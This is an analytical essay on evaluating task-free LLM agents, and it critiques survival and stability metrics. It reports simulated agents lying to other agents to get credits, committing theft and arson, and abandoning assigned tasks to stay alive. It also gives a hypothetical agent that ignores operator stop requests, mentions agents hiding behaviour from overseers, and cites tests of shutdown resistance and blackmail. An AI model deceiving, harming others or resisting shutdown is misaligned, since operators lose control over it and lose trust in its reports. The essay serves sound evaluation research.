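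The models also settled on fewer strategies as they improved, which a consistency measure would record as greater stability. But in the third lineage, gains collapsed at version 12 and stayed low at version 13. Dodgson and colleagues treat the second low result as evidence that the collapse was not a one-off. Both versions were trained on the same three sets of records, so the second result mainly shows that training on those records repeatedly gives poor results. There was only one lineage for each training rule, so the result can't establish that choosing the best-scoring records is generally a mistake.

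HumanEval may have missed some learning, because its problems don't require an agent to find its way around an unfamiliar computer system. A fairer test would put the first and last versions of each model in a new simulated network and ask them to do something unrelated to storage, such as finding out why a program keeps crashing. If the last versions did better, they would have learned more under selection than how to gain storage space.

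## What survival and stability leave out about safety

Safety depends mostly on what an agent does to others, which survival time doesn't measure. An agent that lasted 15 days could have spent them sharing food or burning down its neighbours' homes.

Akkil and colleagues placed ten language-model agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and 120 tools. Each agent has a job, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist, and starts with 3 credits. Its energy falls constantly and recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements for a vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the simulation doesn't stop agents from breaking them. Akkil and colleagues supplied tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings to see which agents would use them.

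All five copies of the town had the same jobs, rules and starting conditions, and only the model differed. The table covers the four towns in which all ten agents used one model. A crime is a completed punch, theft or arson. The counts come from a blog post by Akkil and colleagues.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Crimes per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
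| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | at least 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | at least 0.03 |

The Claude and Gemini agents both survived, but the Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes while the Claude agents committed none. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost as law-abiding as Claude's, but they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. The Grok agents did badly at both surviving and obeying the law. In these four towns, survival did not predict whether the agents obeyed the rules.

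Longer survival can increase harm. The Grok and Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same daily rate, but the Gemini agents committed more in total because they lived longer. If all ten Grok agents had survived 15 days at that rate, they would have committed about 690 crimes.

A stability measure could have missed the problem too. The total number of crimes in the Gemini town rose in nearly a straight line, by about 46 a day, so an evaluator who looked only for changes in the crime rate would have found little to report.

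Survival is easy to mistake for good conduct. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says both Claude and Gemini "maintained order".

### The eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues scored each town on eleven indicators, which they call a deliberately partial scorecard. Some indicators have several parts, and the table gives one figure for each.

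| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
| Votes in favour of proposals | 98% | 55–85% | few votes | no votes | about 55% |
| Buildings that at least 3 agents visited | 88% | 94% | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| Tools that at least 3 agents used | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
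| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Declared relationships, out of all possible | 36% | 48% | not stated | 1% | 38% |
| Inequality of credits (0 is equal) | 0.48 | 0.51 | none left | none left | 0.59 |
| New articles in the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Verified deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| New tools | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed town came first in buildings, tools and posts, although seven of its ten agents died. An evaluator who measured only how much the agents did would have ranked it above the Claude town.

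The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider an approval rate of 55% to 85% healthy. They treat a lower rate as a sign of gridlock and a higher rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, in which proposals pass without real opposition. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to weigh the pros and cons instead of voting for everything. Akkil and colleagues don't treat the 98% figure as purely bad, because they think so many votes point to active involvement.

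The voting procedure may exaggerate the agreement. A proposal passes as soon as seven of the ten agents support it, and the proposer's support counts automatically, which leaves six more votes to win. The Claude agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal, so about three agents usually didn't vote. If they had all voted against, approval would have been about 62%, well inside the healthy range.

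The approval rate also depends on the proposals, since there is nothing wrong with supporting 58 good ones. An evaluator could find out more by having the agents in a saved copy of the town vote on a plainly harmful proposal, such as giving one agent everybody's credits. If they approved that too, their steady voting would be dangerous.

The Claude town also had the most verified deceptions. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions in the five towns, then compared the flagged actions with the records of credits, votes and other events. They verified 39 of the 81 flagged deceptions. They excluded another 11, all from the Claude town, because these were part of declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others reacted. The actions flagged wrongly included truthful complaints about real thefts.

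In a typical deception, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none and would soon shut down, and asked each for one. If a lie like this works, the agent gains credits that help it stay alive, so it scores better on survival time.

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reported the study under a headline that called Claude the safest. That fits the crime figures but leaves out the deceptions. The Claude and Grok agents deceived at similar daily rates, 0.12 deceptions per agent for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok, but the Claude agents had far more time to lie, so their higher total doesn't show that they were the least honest. One lie sent to five agents also counts as five, and the 29 flagged actions in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The classifier may have missed lies in the Gemini town because it belongs to the same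 model family as the agents there.

### The same models in mixed company

The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared the share of each model's actions that broke the rules there with its share in the town where it was the only model:

| Model | On its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
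| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Normative drift means that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. The Grok figures are the best evidence for it. At their old rate, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. They may have picked up better norms, or simply met fewer agents who hit back. In the all-Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start and the victim retaliated at once, which began a long series of reprisals.

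The evidence that Claude agents pick up bad habits is much weaker. All three of their violations came on day 10 from Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade retaliated by threatening Flora once and stealing its credits twice, and committed no other violations in 4,122 actions. The agent with the same job in the all-Claude town committed none in 1,826 actions, but if three violations had fallen at random among the two agents' actions, all three would have been Kade's about a third of the time.

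Agents running the same model in the same town can also behave very differently. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, accounted for 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents. The third Gemini agent committed three, even though its job description included stirring up conflict.

The totals are less reliable than these contrasts. The blog post lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown contains only 237, with no explanation for the difference. The paper also lists 28 arsons for Flora in one place and 56 in another.

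Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but according to the blog post, seven agents had died by then, leaving fewer to commit crimes. An evaluator should therefore divide the number of crimes by the number of agents still alive before looking for a trend.

Because a removal counts as a death, a town that expels arsonists gets a lower survival score than one that lets them stay. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationship with Flora broke down. A news report, Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, adds that Mira also voted to remove its partner, after both had turned to arson.

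### How far to trust the town results

Akkil and colleagues published only one run of each town. They also chose cheaper models to keep down the cost of 15-day runs, so the results don't describe each company's best model at the time, and newer models have since come out.

The instructions pushed the agents towards some of the crimes. Each agent had to maintain an "influence" level, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to raise it, while warning that violence was criminal. Verdict reports 507 physical conflicts and 111 arsons in the Gemini town, so about three quarters of its crimes were of a kind the prompt had suggested. All the models received the same prompt, so comparing them is still fair, but a model working as an office assistant, without a punching tool, would have little opportunity to behave this way.

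These agents weren't entirely task-free either. The prompt told them that they would die if their energy reached zero and that their ultimate goal was to live, explore and thrive, so the GPT-5-mini agents failed at something they had been asked to do. Akkil and colleagues label the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", but by their definitions that label requires an intact population, and a town that loses everybody is a collapse.

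Emergence AI, which built the platform and ran the study, sells agent systems. It concluded that models alone can't be made reliable and that agents need an extra safety layer based on formal verification, in which developers prove mathematically that a system can't do certain things. The company's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though not to reject the data. No independent team seems to have published one yet, although the company has released the prompts, settings and logs.

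Outside researchers have been cautious about the results. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the computer scientist Adrian Kosowski warns against reading too much into single runs. He says such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they find. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University sees the town as a way to explore what might happen, not a forecast.

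A replication could run several towns per model and rotate the jobs in the mixed towns so that each model takes every job. It could also remove the sentence about punching and influence. If the Gemini agents still committed hundreds of crimes, the model would have to be the main cause.

Despite these weaknesses, a single town with ten survivors and 683 crimes is enough to show that survival doesn't guarantee lawful conduct. Researchers would need many more towns to find out how often agents survive without behaving lawfully.

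### When the operator wants the agent to stop

Besides the harm to other agents discussed above, survival measures create a conflict between an agent and the people in charge of it, who sometimes need to switch it off.

Suppose an evaluator runs two agents 100 times each for up to 15 days. On day 6, operators issue a stop request in 40 of each agent's runs. Agent A always stops, while agent B ignores the request in 30 of the 40. No run ends early for any other reason.

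| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average running time | 11.4 days | 14.1 days |
| Survival estimate if stops count as censoring | 15 days | 15 days |
| Runs that operators stopped | 40% | 10% |
| Stop requests obeyed | 100% | 25% |

If the evaluator counts stops as failures, agent B wins by 2.7 days because it disobeys stop requests. Treating stops as censoring, as in the earlier discussion, removes that advantage but makes the two agents look identical. Reporting stops as a separate kind of ending is no better, because agent B then appears to have rarely given operators a reason to intervene. Only the last row shows the problem, and the evaluator can calculate it only if somebody records every stop request, including those that had no effect.

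An agent can also avoid being stopped without disobeying anyone by hiding the behaviour that would make operators step in. Evaluators should therefore send some stop requests at random times and read the full logs of some runs in which nobody intervened.

### Refusing to cross the poison

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* reports agents giving up an assigned task when it threatened their lives. The experiments used a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, and a food source provides 50. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill one another and take the victim's energy. The prompt includes these rules, and the fact that agents die when their energy runs out, but no instruction to survive.

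For one experiment, the researchers added a task, which was to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other a poison zone lay across it, and the prompt warned the agent that it would die soon after stepping in. The table shows how often each model complied:

| Model | Safe route | Through poison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
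| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per model in each version. If so, overall compliance clearly fell, from 45 trials out of 48 to 31, but the result for any one model is less certain. A fall from six out of six to two out of six, or an equally large rise, would happen by chance about 6% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the difference between 50% and 33% is a single trial.

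The agents that refused may have done so because they expected to fail, rather than because they valued their lives above the task. The three models that always complied advanced an average of 6.7 squares north through poison, compared with 12.7 to 14.0 on the safe route, so many of their agents probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that expected this would have given up nothing by staying out. A better version of the test would use a poison that kills only after the agent has delivered the treasure, so that an agent that refused would be choosing survival over a task it could complete.

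Refusals raise survival time regardless of the reason for them. A survival ranking would put GPT-4o, which usually refused, above GPT-4.1, which always obeyed the operator. An agent that disobeyed a harmful order would get the same credit as one that abandoned useful work, so the evaluator has to examine the order itself.

### Instinct or imitation

The researchers describe their findings as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but they also propose that the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They leave open whether the models have formed real goals or are matching patterns in text.

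In another experiment, the researchers put two agents with 20 units of energy each on a grid without food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and the two Gemini models each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

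The researchers think GPT-4o's drop in attacks suggests a real instinct, because the model stopped attacking once the danger was only a game. But an instinct that mostly disappears after one sentence is weak, and a model that imitates whatever kind of text it seems to be in would also be sensitive to wording. Simple imitation doesn't clearly predict fewer attacks, though, since players in stories about games often kill freely. About six trials per model are too few to tell which explanation is right.

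The claim that every model showed survival-oriented behaviour is also hard to test, because the researchers count attacking, sharing and reproducing as forms of it. An agent that gives away energy when it has almost none shortens its own life. If that counts as survival-oriented too, it is hard to think of any behaviour that wouldn't.

The prompt may have encouraged agents to act like living things. In it, the researchers mentioned dying, gave each agent its age, parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". In preliminary tests, they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases and saw similar behaviour. They could go further by describing the same rules without any biological words, for example by saying that a process ends when a counter reaches zero. If agents protected the counter just as strongly, it would be less likely that they were imitating stories about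 death.

An operator whose agent refuses to stop has the same problem under either explanation, but the difference matters for predicting what the agent will do next. Imitation should vary with the wording and the situation, so changing the prompt might solve the problem. An agent with a lasting goal of staying alive would probably pursue it under many descriptions of its situation and try another way when the first one fails.

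*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) cites more direct evidence about shutdown, from tests in which models deceived people, resorted to blackmail and resisted being shut down. These results show that models can resist shutdown in some test situations, but not how often they would in ordinary use. Szeider's agents, however, made no attempt to outlast their sessions, and Mira voted for its own removal. Whether an agent avoids shutdown seems to depend heavily on its circumstances, so an evaluator has to test for it in conditions close to those the agent will work in.

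### A proposal to limit these traits

Boddy and Joseph argue that regulators should measure and limit an agent's agency, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into three traits. Preference rigidity is how consistently an agent keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its methods rather than the goal.

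Stability and persistence measures reward similar traits. An agent with rigid preferences changes little within or between runs. One that pursues its goal past every obstacle keeps interacting for longer. Rath's stability index counts human interventions as a sign of drift, so an agent that never needs people scores well. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by increasing the traits that Boddy and Joseph want to limit.

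They suggest controlling each trait with a slider that works inside the model. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, would estimate how strongly a trait is present. The system would then shift that activity:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the list of numbers that the model computes at one of its layers, v is the direction associated with the trait and α is the size of the shift. The target for each trait lies between −1 and 1. If the reading for goal persistence were 0.8 and the target 0.2, a controller would push against that direction until the reading came down to 0.2.

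Regulators could use such readings to require agents to pass tests before release, as cars undergo crash tests. They could also set lower caps on agency for sensitive uses, let insurers charge more for agents with more agency, and ban agents above a maximum level.

Boddy and Joseph offer no experiments and say the method needs testing. They adapt it from a system that read and changed a chat model's internal representation of its user, such as the user's age or education. A trait that shows over thousands of actions may be much harder to locate than a belief about someone's age. It may also be hard to separate from ability, because an agent needs skill to find a way around an obstacle. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models often don't have.

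The proposal treats some stability as desirable. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest high goal persistence, because the agent has to be reliable, but low rigidity and little independence. That combination would be safe only if the agent didn't treat its operators as another obstacle to its goal.

### How stability and survival help safety

Agents take less work to oversee when their behaviour is stable. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen actions from an agent's first week and finds no violations, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that week's actions broke the rules. That result still applies the following week if the agent behaves the same way in similar situations, but the auditor has to repeat the check if its behaviour drifts.

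Unexpected changes are also easier to notice when an agent's behaviour is usually steady. Chiera includes drift, rule violations and early signs of failure among the measures that can matter as much as success. Kosowski calls goal drift the most dangerous problem, because the agent's aims can move away from what people intended. Stability makes an agent safer when it keeps the agent to the intended aim.

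It is less clear how much warning operators would get. Akkil and colleagues report in their paper that the towns' crime records diverged within the first week, and they think early prediction is feasible. But in their blog post, they suggest that agent societies can collapse so suddenly that monitoring and intervening may be too slow. They could test early prediction by forecasting the outcomes of new towns from the first three days alone.

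Collapse can itself be dangerous. If the GPT-5-mini agents had been running a hospital's supply system, their clean record would not have protected patients once the agents stopped working. Agents that stop halfway through a job can also leave a payment half-processed or a valve open. For systems that people depend on, operators need both a low risk of unplanned failure and a way to shut the agent down safely.

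### Stable norms and stable pursuit

A single score can combine two kinds of stability that are worth separating. An agent has stable norms if it keeps to the same limits throughout a run, such as telling the truth and stopping when an operator asks. It has stable pursuit if it keeps working towards the same end despite whatever gets in the way.

An evaluator can test how an agent responds to an obstacle separately from how it responds to being told to stop. For example, three agents could be tested while each has a project under way. In 50 test situations a tool breaks, and in another 50 an operator tells the agent to stop.

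| Agent | Continues after a tool breaks | Continues after a stop request | Continues overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 45% |
| B | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85% |
| C | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5% |

A general persistence score ranks agent B first, although B ignores most stop requests. Most operators would want agent A, because it works around broken tools and still stops when told. Agent C is as obedient as A but gives up too easily to be much use.

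To check whether the norm is stable, the evaluator would repeat the test with saved copies from later in the run, and with more at stake. Kade kept to the rules for nine days and broke them only after repeated arson, so a test in calm conditions would probably have missed the change.

People also need to be able to correct an agent's norms. An agent should accept an increase in its spending limit from 10 credits to 20 if its operator makes the change, but not if another agent merely claims that the limit is now 20. A measure that counts both changes as instability would penalise the agent for following its operator, and one that rewards flexibility would favour an agent that anyone can persuade.

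Some limits don't have to depend on the agent's norms. Akkil and colleagues recommend that the software check certain conditions before carrying out an action and block the action if they aren't met, whatever the agent has decided. Operators could build a stop control in the same way, outside the agent's reach. The study didn't test how well such checks prevent crime, because it deliberately left the criminal tools available. Such checks would do little about the deceptions, which agents carried out through ordinary messages. To catch those, Akkil and colleagues had to compare the agents' claims with the record of what each agent had.

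## A worked evaluation with several measures

Besides survival, stability and broken rules, evaluators can measure what an agent has learned to do. Several methods do this without assigning a task during the run, but each requires someone to decide what counts as an achievement.

### Goals withheld from the agent

The most direct way to test what the agent has learned is to let it run freely and then ask it to achieve goals it has not been told about, as with the probe tasks used for validation. Colas and colleagues point out that the experimenter chooses these goals, so the score is biased towards what the experimenter considers relevant. For example, an agent that learned to juggle gets no credit if all the goals involve cooking.

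In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there without an assigned task, although a file in their workspace described them as curious and easily bored. They stacked towers, bowled the rock at cubes and drew patterns on the ground. The researchers then gave these agents, and others with no experience of the island, four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better.

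The inexperienced agents are an important control because a language model starts the run with a great deal of knowledge from training. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) criticises many tests of learning for using familiar settings whose rules may be in the model's training data. If an agent solves 15 of 20 withheld tasks after a free run and a fresh copy solves 14, the first agent probably learned little from the run that the tasks could measure.

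Cloos and colleagues also edited the agents' memory files. Deleting the notes on a technique made agents worse at the task that required it, and deleting a false belief improved performance, so the agents were using what they had written down. Some agents found a technique that the designers hadn't known was possible on the island. A list of withheld goals can miss abilities like this, because designers can't write a test for something they don't know is possible.

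### A free period followed by tests

In 2018, Emilio Cartoni and Gianluca Baldassarre proposed dividing an agent's life into two phases. In a long intrinsic phase, the agent explores without goals, rewards or guidance. In the extrinsic phase, evaluators test it on tasks that represent everything they could ask of it in the same environment. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) compares the phases to childhood and adulthood. Because all agents face the same tests, evaluators can compare agents that have taught themselves different things.

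Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020), in *REAL-X*, applied it to a simulated robot arm at a kitchen table. The robot had 15 million steps of 5 milliseconds each, or 20.83 hours, to explore freely. It then faced 50 tasks. In each, it saw a target arrangement of one to three objects and had 50 seconds to reproduce it. An object that ended up d centimetres from its target scored

e^(−0.139d),

which is 1 at the target, 0.5 at 5 cm, 0.25 at 10 cm and 0.06 at 20 cm.

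In a version with one object, camera images and a ready-made pushing movement, the best system averaged 0.234 over 30 repetitions, compared with 0.021 for random actions. When the robot had to control its joints directly, the best system scored 0.149 and random actions 0.038. The random score nearly doubled because the controls changed, so evaluators need a new baseline for each version of a test.

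An average score of 0.234 could mean that the object always ended up about 10.5 cm from its target, or that the robot placed it perfectly in nearly a quarter of the tasks and left it far away in the rest. These are different abilities, so the evaluator should publish the individual scores.

In the simplest version, only about one in six of the robot's 15,000 free-phase movements hit the object and moved it more than a centimetre, so counting actions would have greatly overstated how often the robot interacted with it.

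The robot doesn't know its future tasks, but its developers know what kind to expect, so they can design its curiosity around moving objects. A high score may therefore partly reflect the developers' foresight. Sigaud and colleagues add that the evaluation design measures what an agent has learned so far, but not whether it would go on learning indefinitely.

### Counting new goals

To address that question, Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting how many different goals an agent has found or mastered over time. If the total levels off at a constant, the learning is not open-ended. If it keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, it is. A short run may not be enough to tell these cases apart, as two invented agents show:

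| Day | Goals mastered by agent X | Goals mastered by agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 15 | 28 | 28 |
| 100 | 46 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 37 |

X and Y have nearly the same value after 15 days, but X follows 10 × ln(1 + t), which grows without limit, while Y follows 37t/(t + 5), which never passes 37.

The count also depends on what the observer considers new. One of the island agents spent the second half of its run laying out patterns, including a star, an octagon, a hexagram and constellations such as Orion. An observer who counts each pattern separately will see steady growth, while one who counts "making patterns" as a single activity will see none. Cloos and colleagues used a fixed list of activities, so their totals had to level off eventually, however inventive the agents were. If every distinct goal is counted instead, an agent that counts to ever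 higher numbers will never run out of new ones.

Before the run, an evaluator should therefore publish the rule for what counts as new. Asking the agent to achieve each goal again later also helps distinguish mastery from accidental success.

### Judging whether behaviour is interesting

Colas and colleagues argue that human judgement has a place in evaluating open-ended agents because these agents are meant to produce behaviour that people find interesting. Ideally, judges would interact with the agent, set it goals and look for what it does well. They could then credit achievements that nobody had thought to list in advance.

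Human judgement is slow and subjective, and an agent that describes its work vividly may impress people more than one that does better work. Judges should see randomly chosen parts of each run instead of highlights, without knowing which agent they are judging.

Language models are cheaper to use as judges than people, but their judgments don't always match people's. In *Creative Agents*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) had four agents construct buildings in Minecraft from 20 descriptions, such as a huge volcano made of ice. GPT-4V and 49 people then judged the results. In choices between two buildings, GPT-4V's pick matched the human majority's 62.5% of the time. When the researchers compared scores instead, agreement was 67% overall and between 52% and 71% on the separate criteria. Random choices would match about half the time.

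Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model could be a good choice for evaluating creative tasks. Because people and the model ranked the same two agents highest, the data support using the model to compare agents over many buildings, but not to judge a single building. Newer models may agree with people more often, but an evaluator would have to check this for the behaviour being evaluated.

Cloos and colleagues also used a model to judge how playful the agents' behaviour was. They took sensible precautions, such as removing model names from the transcripts, comparing equal ten-hour periods and giving the judge examples of human play to anchor its scale. However, they added up the ratings of all the episodes in a run, so ten episodes rated 30 would score higher than three rated 90.

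### Value coherence

*Bridging Values and Behavior*, published in April 2026, proposes three measures for scoring an agent against its persona, which consists of weights on seven values, including achievement, stewardship (looking after one's surroundings) and hedonism (seeking pleasure). The value an agent accrues over a run is

ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇,

where wᵢ is the weight on value i and ΔVᵢ is a score from 0 to 10 for how far the run advanced it. Suppose a run earns 6 for stewardship, 1 for hedonism and nothing else. A persona with weights of 0.8 on stewardship and 0.2 on hedonism accrues 5.0, but one with these weights reversed accrues only 2.0.

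Preference alignment measures whether the agent's behaviour reveals its persona. A judge who sees only the actions infers how the agent ranks the seven values, and the evaluator compares this ranking with the assigned one. The basic formula, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs of values in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Seven values form 21 pairs, so a judge who gets 19 right gives a score of (19 − 2)/21 = 0.81. The published measure weights some pairs more than others. Action diversity is the number of different types of action the agent used.

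The researchers compared their own system, ValuePlanner, with four other methods in a simulated household. ValuePlanner accrued an average value of 17.1, while the others accrued between 7.6 and 11.9. It also used about 16 types of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the others. Preference alignment differed little between the five methods, from 0.75 to 0.81, and the method with the highest alignment accrued the least value.

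ValuePlanner was instructed to maximise the same weighted sum that the evaluators used to score it, so its accrued value is close to an ordinary score on an assigned task. An agent can easily score high on action diversity without acting purposefully, because trying every available action once earns the maximum score.

A GPT-5 model scored value and alignment. The researchers compared its value scores with the judgements of 13 people and reported a strong correlation. In a second study, people inferred personas from 16 runs more accurately than chance, but ValuePlanner had produced all 16, so the result doesn't show how well the measure works for other agents.

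High alignment isn't a sign of safety either, since an agent with a thief's persona would score well by stealing.

### Three agents in thirty worlds

Suppose an operator wants to leave an agent running between jobs in a simulated town, where it will share food and tools with scripted residents. The operator has to choose between agents A, B and C. Before starting any runs, the evaluator asks three questions about each agent: will it still be running when the operator needs it, could it do a job if asked, and will it harm the residents?

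Each agent runs in ten worlds, generated from different random seeds, for up to 15 days. An agent dies permanently when its energy reaches zero, and each day consists of 100 actions. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't tell the agent to survive. Programs, not language models, calculate all the scores:

- Survival is the restricted mean over the first 15 days.
- Stability compares the choices of a copy saved on day 1 with those of the last saved copy in the same 50 situations. It is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means no change.
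- The probe score is the number of withheld tasks, out of 20, that the last saved copies from at least six of the ten worlds can solve.
- A violation is one act of taking or damaging a resident's property without permission.

The evaluator leaves out value coherence because value accrued and alignment require an assigned persona, which these agents don't have. The results, with two baselines, are:

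| Agent | Survival (days) | Stability | Probe tasks solved | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.6 | 0.97 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| B | 12.1 | 0.81 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| C | 14.2 | 0.88 | 15 of 20 | 37 |
| No-op agent | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Script that eats when hungry and otherwise stands still | 14.5 | 1.00 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

Survival and stability both rank A first, C second and B third. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because in this town both measures favour an agent that eats and does little else. The script can't solve any of the probe tasks, yet it does almost as well as A on survival and better on stability.

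The survival ranking is also uncertain. A died in one world, on day 11. B died in four, on days 4, 7, 9 and 11, and C died in two, on days 9 and 13. All the other runs reached day 15, so no run was censored early. A outlived B by 2.5 days on average, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.5 to 5.5. It outlived C by an average of 0.4 days, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0. Both intervals include zero, so A may have no advantage over either agent.

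The difference in probe scores between A and B is much clearer. B solved the one task that A solved and 12 more, and two equally capable agents would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,000 times. The evidence that C is better than B is much weaker. C solved four tasks that B didn't, and B solved two that C didn't, but equally capable agents would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time.

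To find out why B's stability is low, the evaluator gives B's day-1 copies the notes that B wrote later. Stability then rises from 0.81 to 0.94, which suggests that most of the change in B's behaviour came from what it had learned. The evaluator reports the rest as unexplained.

The violation counts depend on how often each agent had an opportunity to commit one. A came within reach of unattended property only 4 times, compared with 310 times for B and 290 for C. A's clean record is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more active. B's record is better evidence, but an agent that broke the rules in 26% of worlds would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten worlds without a violation. C took or damaged property in six of its ten worlds.

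| Agent | Claims the data support | Claims the data don't support |
|---|---|---|
| A | It usually lasts 15 days in this town and can do little of what the probes test | It is the most competent agent; it would respect property if it were active |
| B | It is much more capable than A on these tasks and left property alone despite many opportunities | It will never break the rules; its changes in behaviour are drift |
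| C | It can do many of the probe tasks but often breaks the rules | It is more capable than B; it would live as long without stealing |

On this evidence, B is the best candidate for a supervised trial. It died in four of its ten worlds, so the operator should keep a backup copy and find out what killed it.

### What a single total would hide

To combine the results, the evaluator would have to put the four measures on a common scale. One way is to divide survival by 15 and probe tasks by 20, leave stability as it is and score violations as 1 − v/100, where v is their number. The choice of weights then determines the winner:

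| Weights for survival, stability, probes and violations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | **0.88** | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | **0.82** | 0.80 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.75 | **0.80** |

The ranking also depends on how each measure is scaled. With equal weights, C is only 0.02 behind B. If the evaluator scored violations as 1 − v/37, so that the worst agent gets zero, C would drop to 0.64 and finish last, even though its behaviour had not changed.

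A total also lets success on tasks offset harm. With equal weights and the original scale, solving one more probe task adds 0.0125 and each violation subtracts 0.0025, so one extra task makes up for five thefts. Few operators would agree to that trade-off if asked directly, but they accept it when they choose an agent by its total. It is better to publish the four results separately, as Akkil and colleagues did with the eleven indicators for their towns. An operator who needs a rule can reject any agent that steals or lasts less than ten days on average, and then compare the rest on the probe tasks.

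### What the report has to state

The figures for A, B and C mean little to a reader who doesn't know the conditions of the runs. The prompt is especially easy to leave out when an agent has no task. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that an agent's own goals are always constrained by its implementation or system prompt, however vague that prompt is. Szeider's prompt, for example, described his agents as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose proactively what to explore. Because he published the whole prompt, readers can see that it encouraged activity. Cloos and colleagues tested how much such instructions mattered by running five more agents with a shorter system prompt and without the file that called them curious.

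The harness can shape behaviour just as much. On the island, it told the agents to continue whenever they stopped, and some agents rested by answering with a single dot. It also returned the objects to their original places every hour, which may be why one agent made a different pattern each hour. In Szeider's study, Claude Sonnet 4 could write up to 1,200 tokens per response and Claude Opus 4.1 up to 4,096, so differences between their runs may partly reflect these limits.

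A report on the three agents would need at least these entries:

| Item | What the report states in the example |
|---|---|
| Rule of death | Energy reaches zero; death is permanent |
| Clock | Simulated days of 100 actions each, up to day 15 |
| Prompt | The full text, which explains the rules but gives no instruction to survive |
| Harness | Model versions and settings, memory, tools, response limits, and what happens when the agent stops |
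| Baselines | A no-op agent and a script that eats when hungry, in the same town |
| Independent worlds | Ten per agent, each with a different seed and one evaluated agent |
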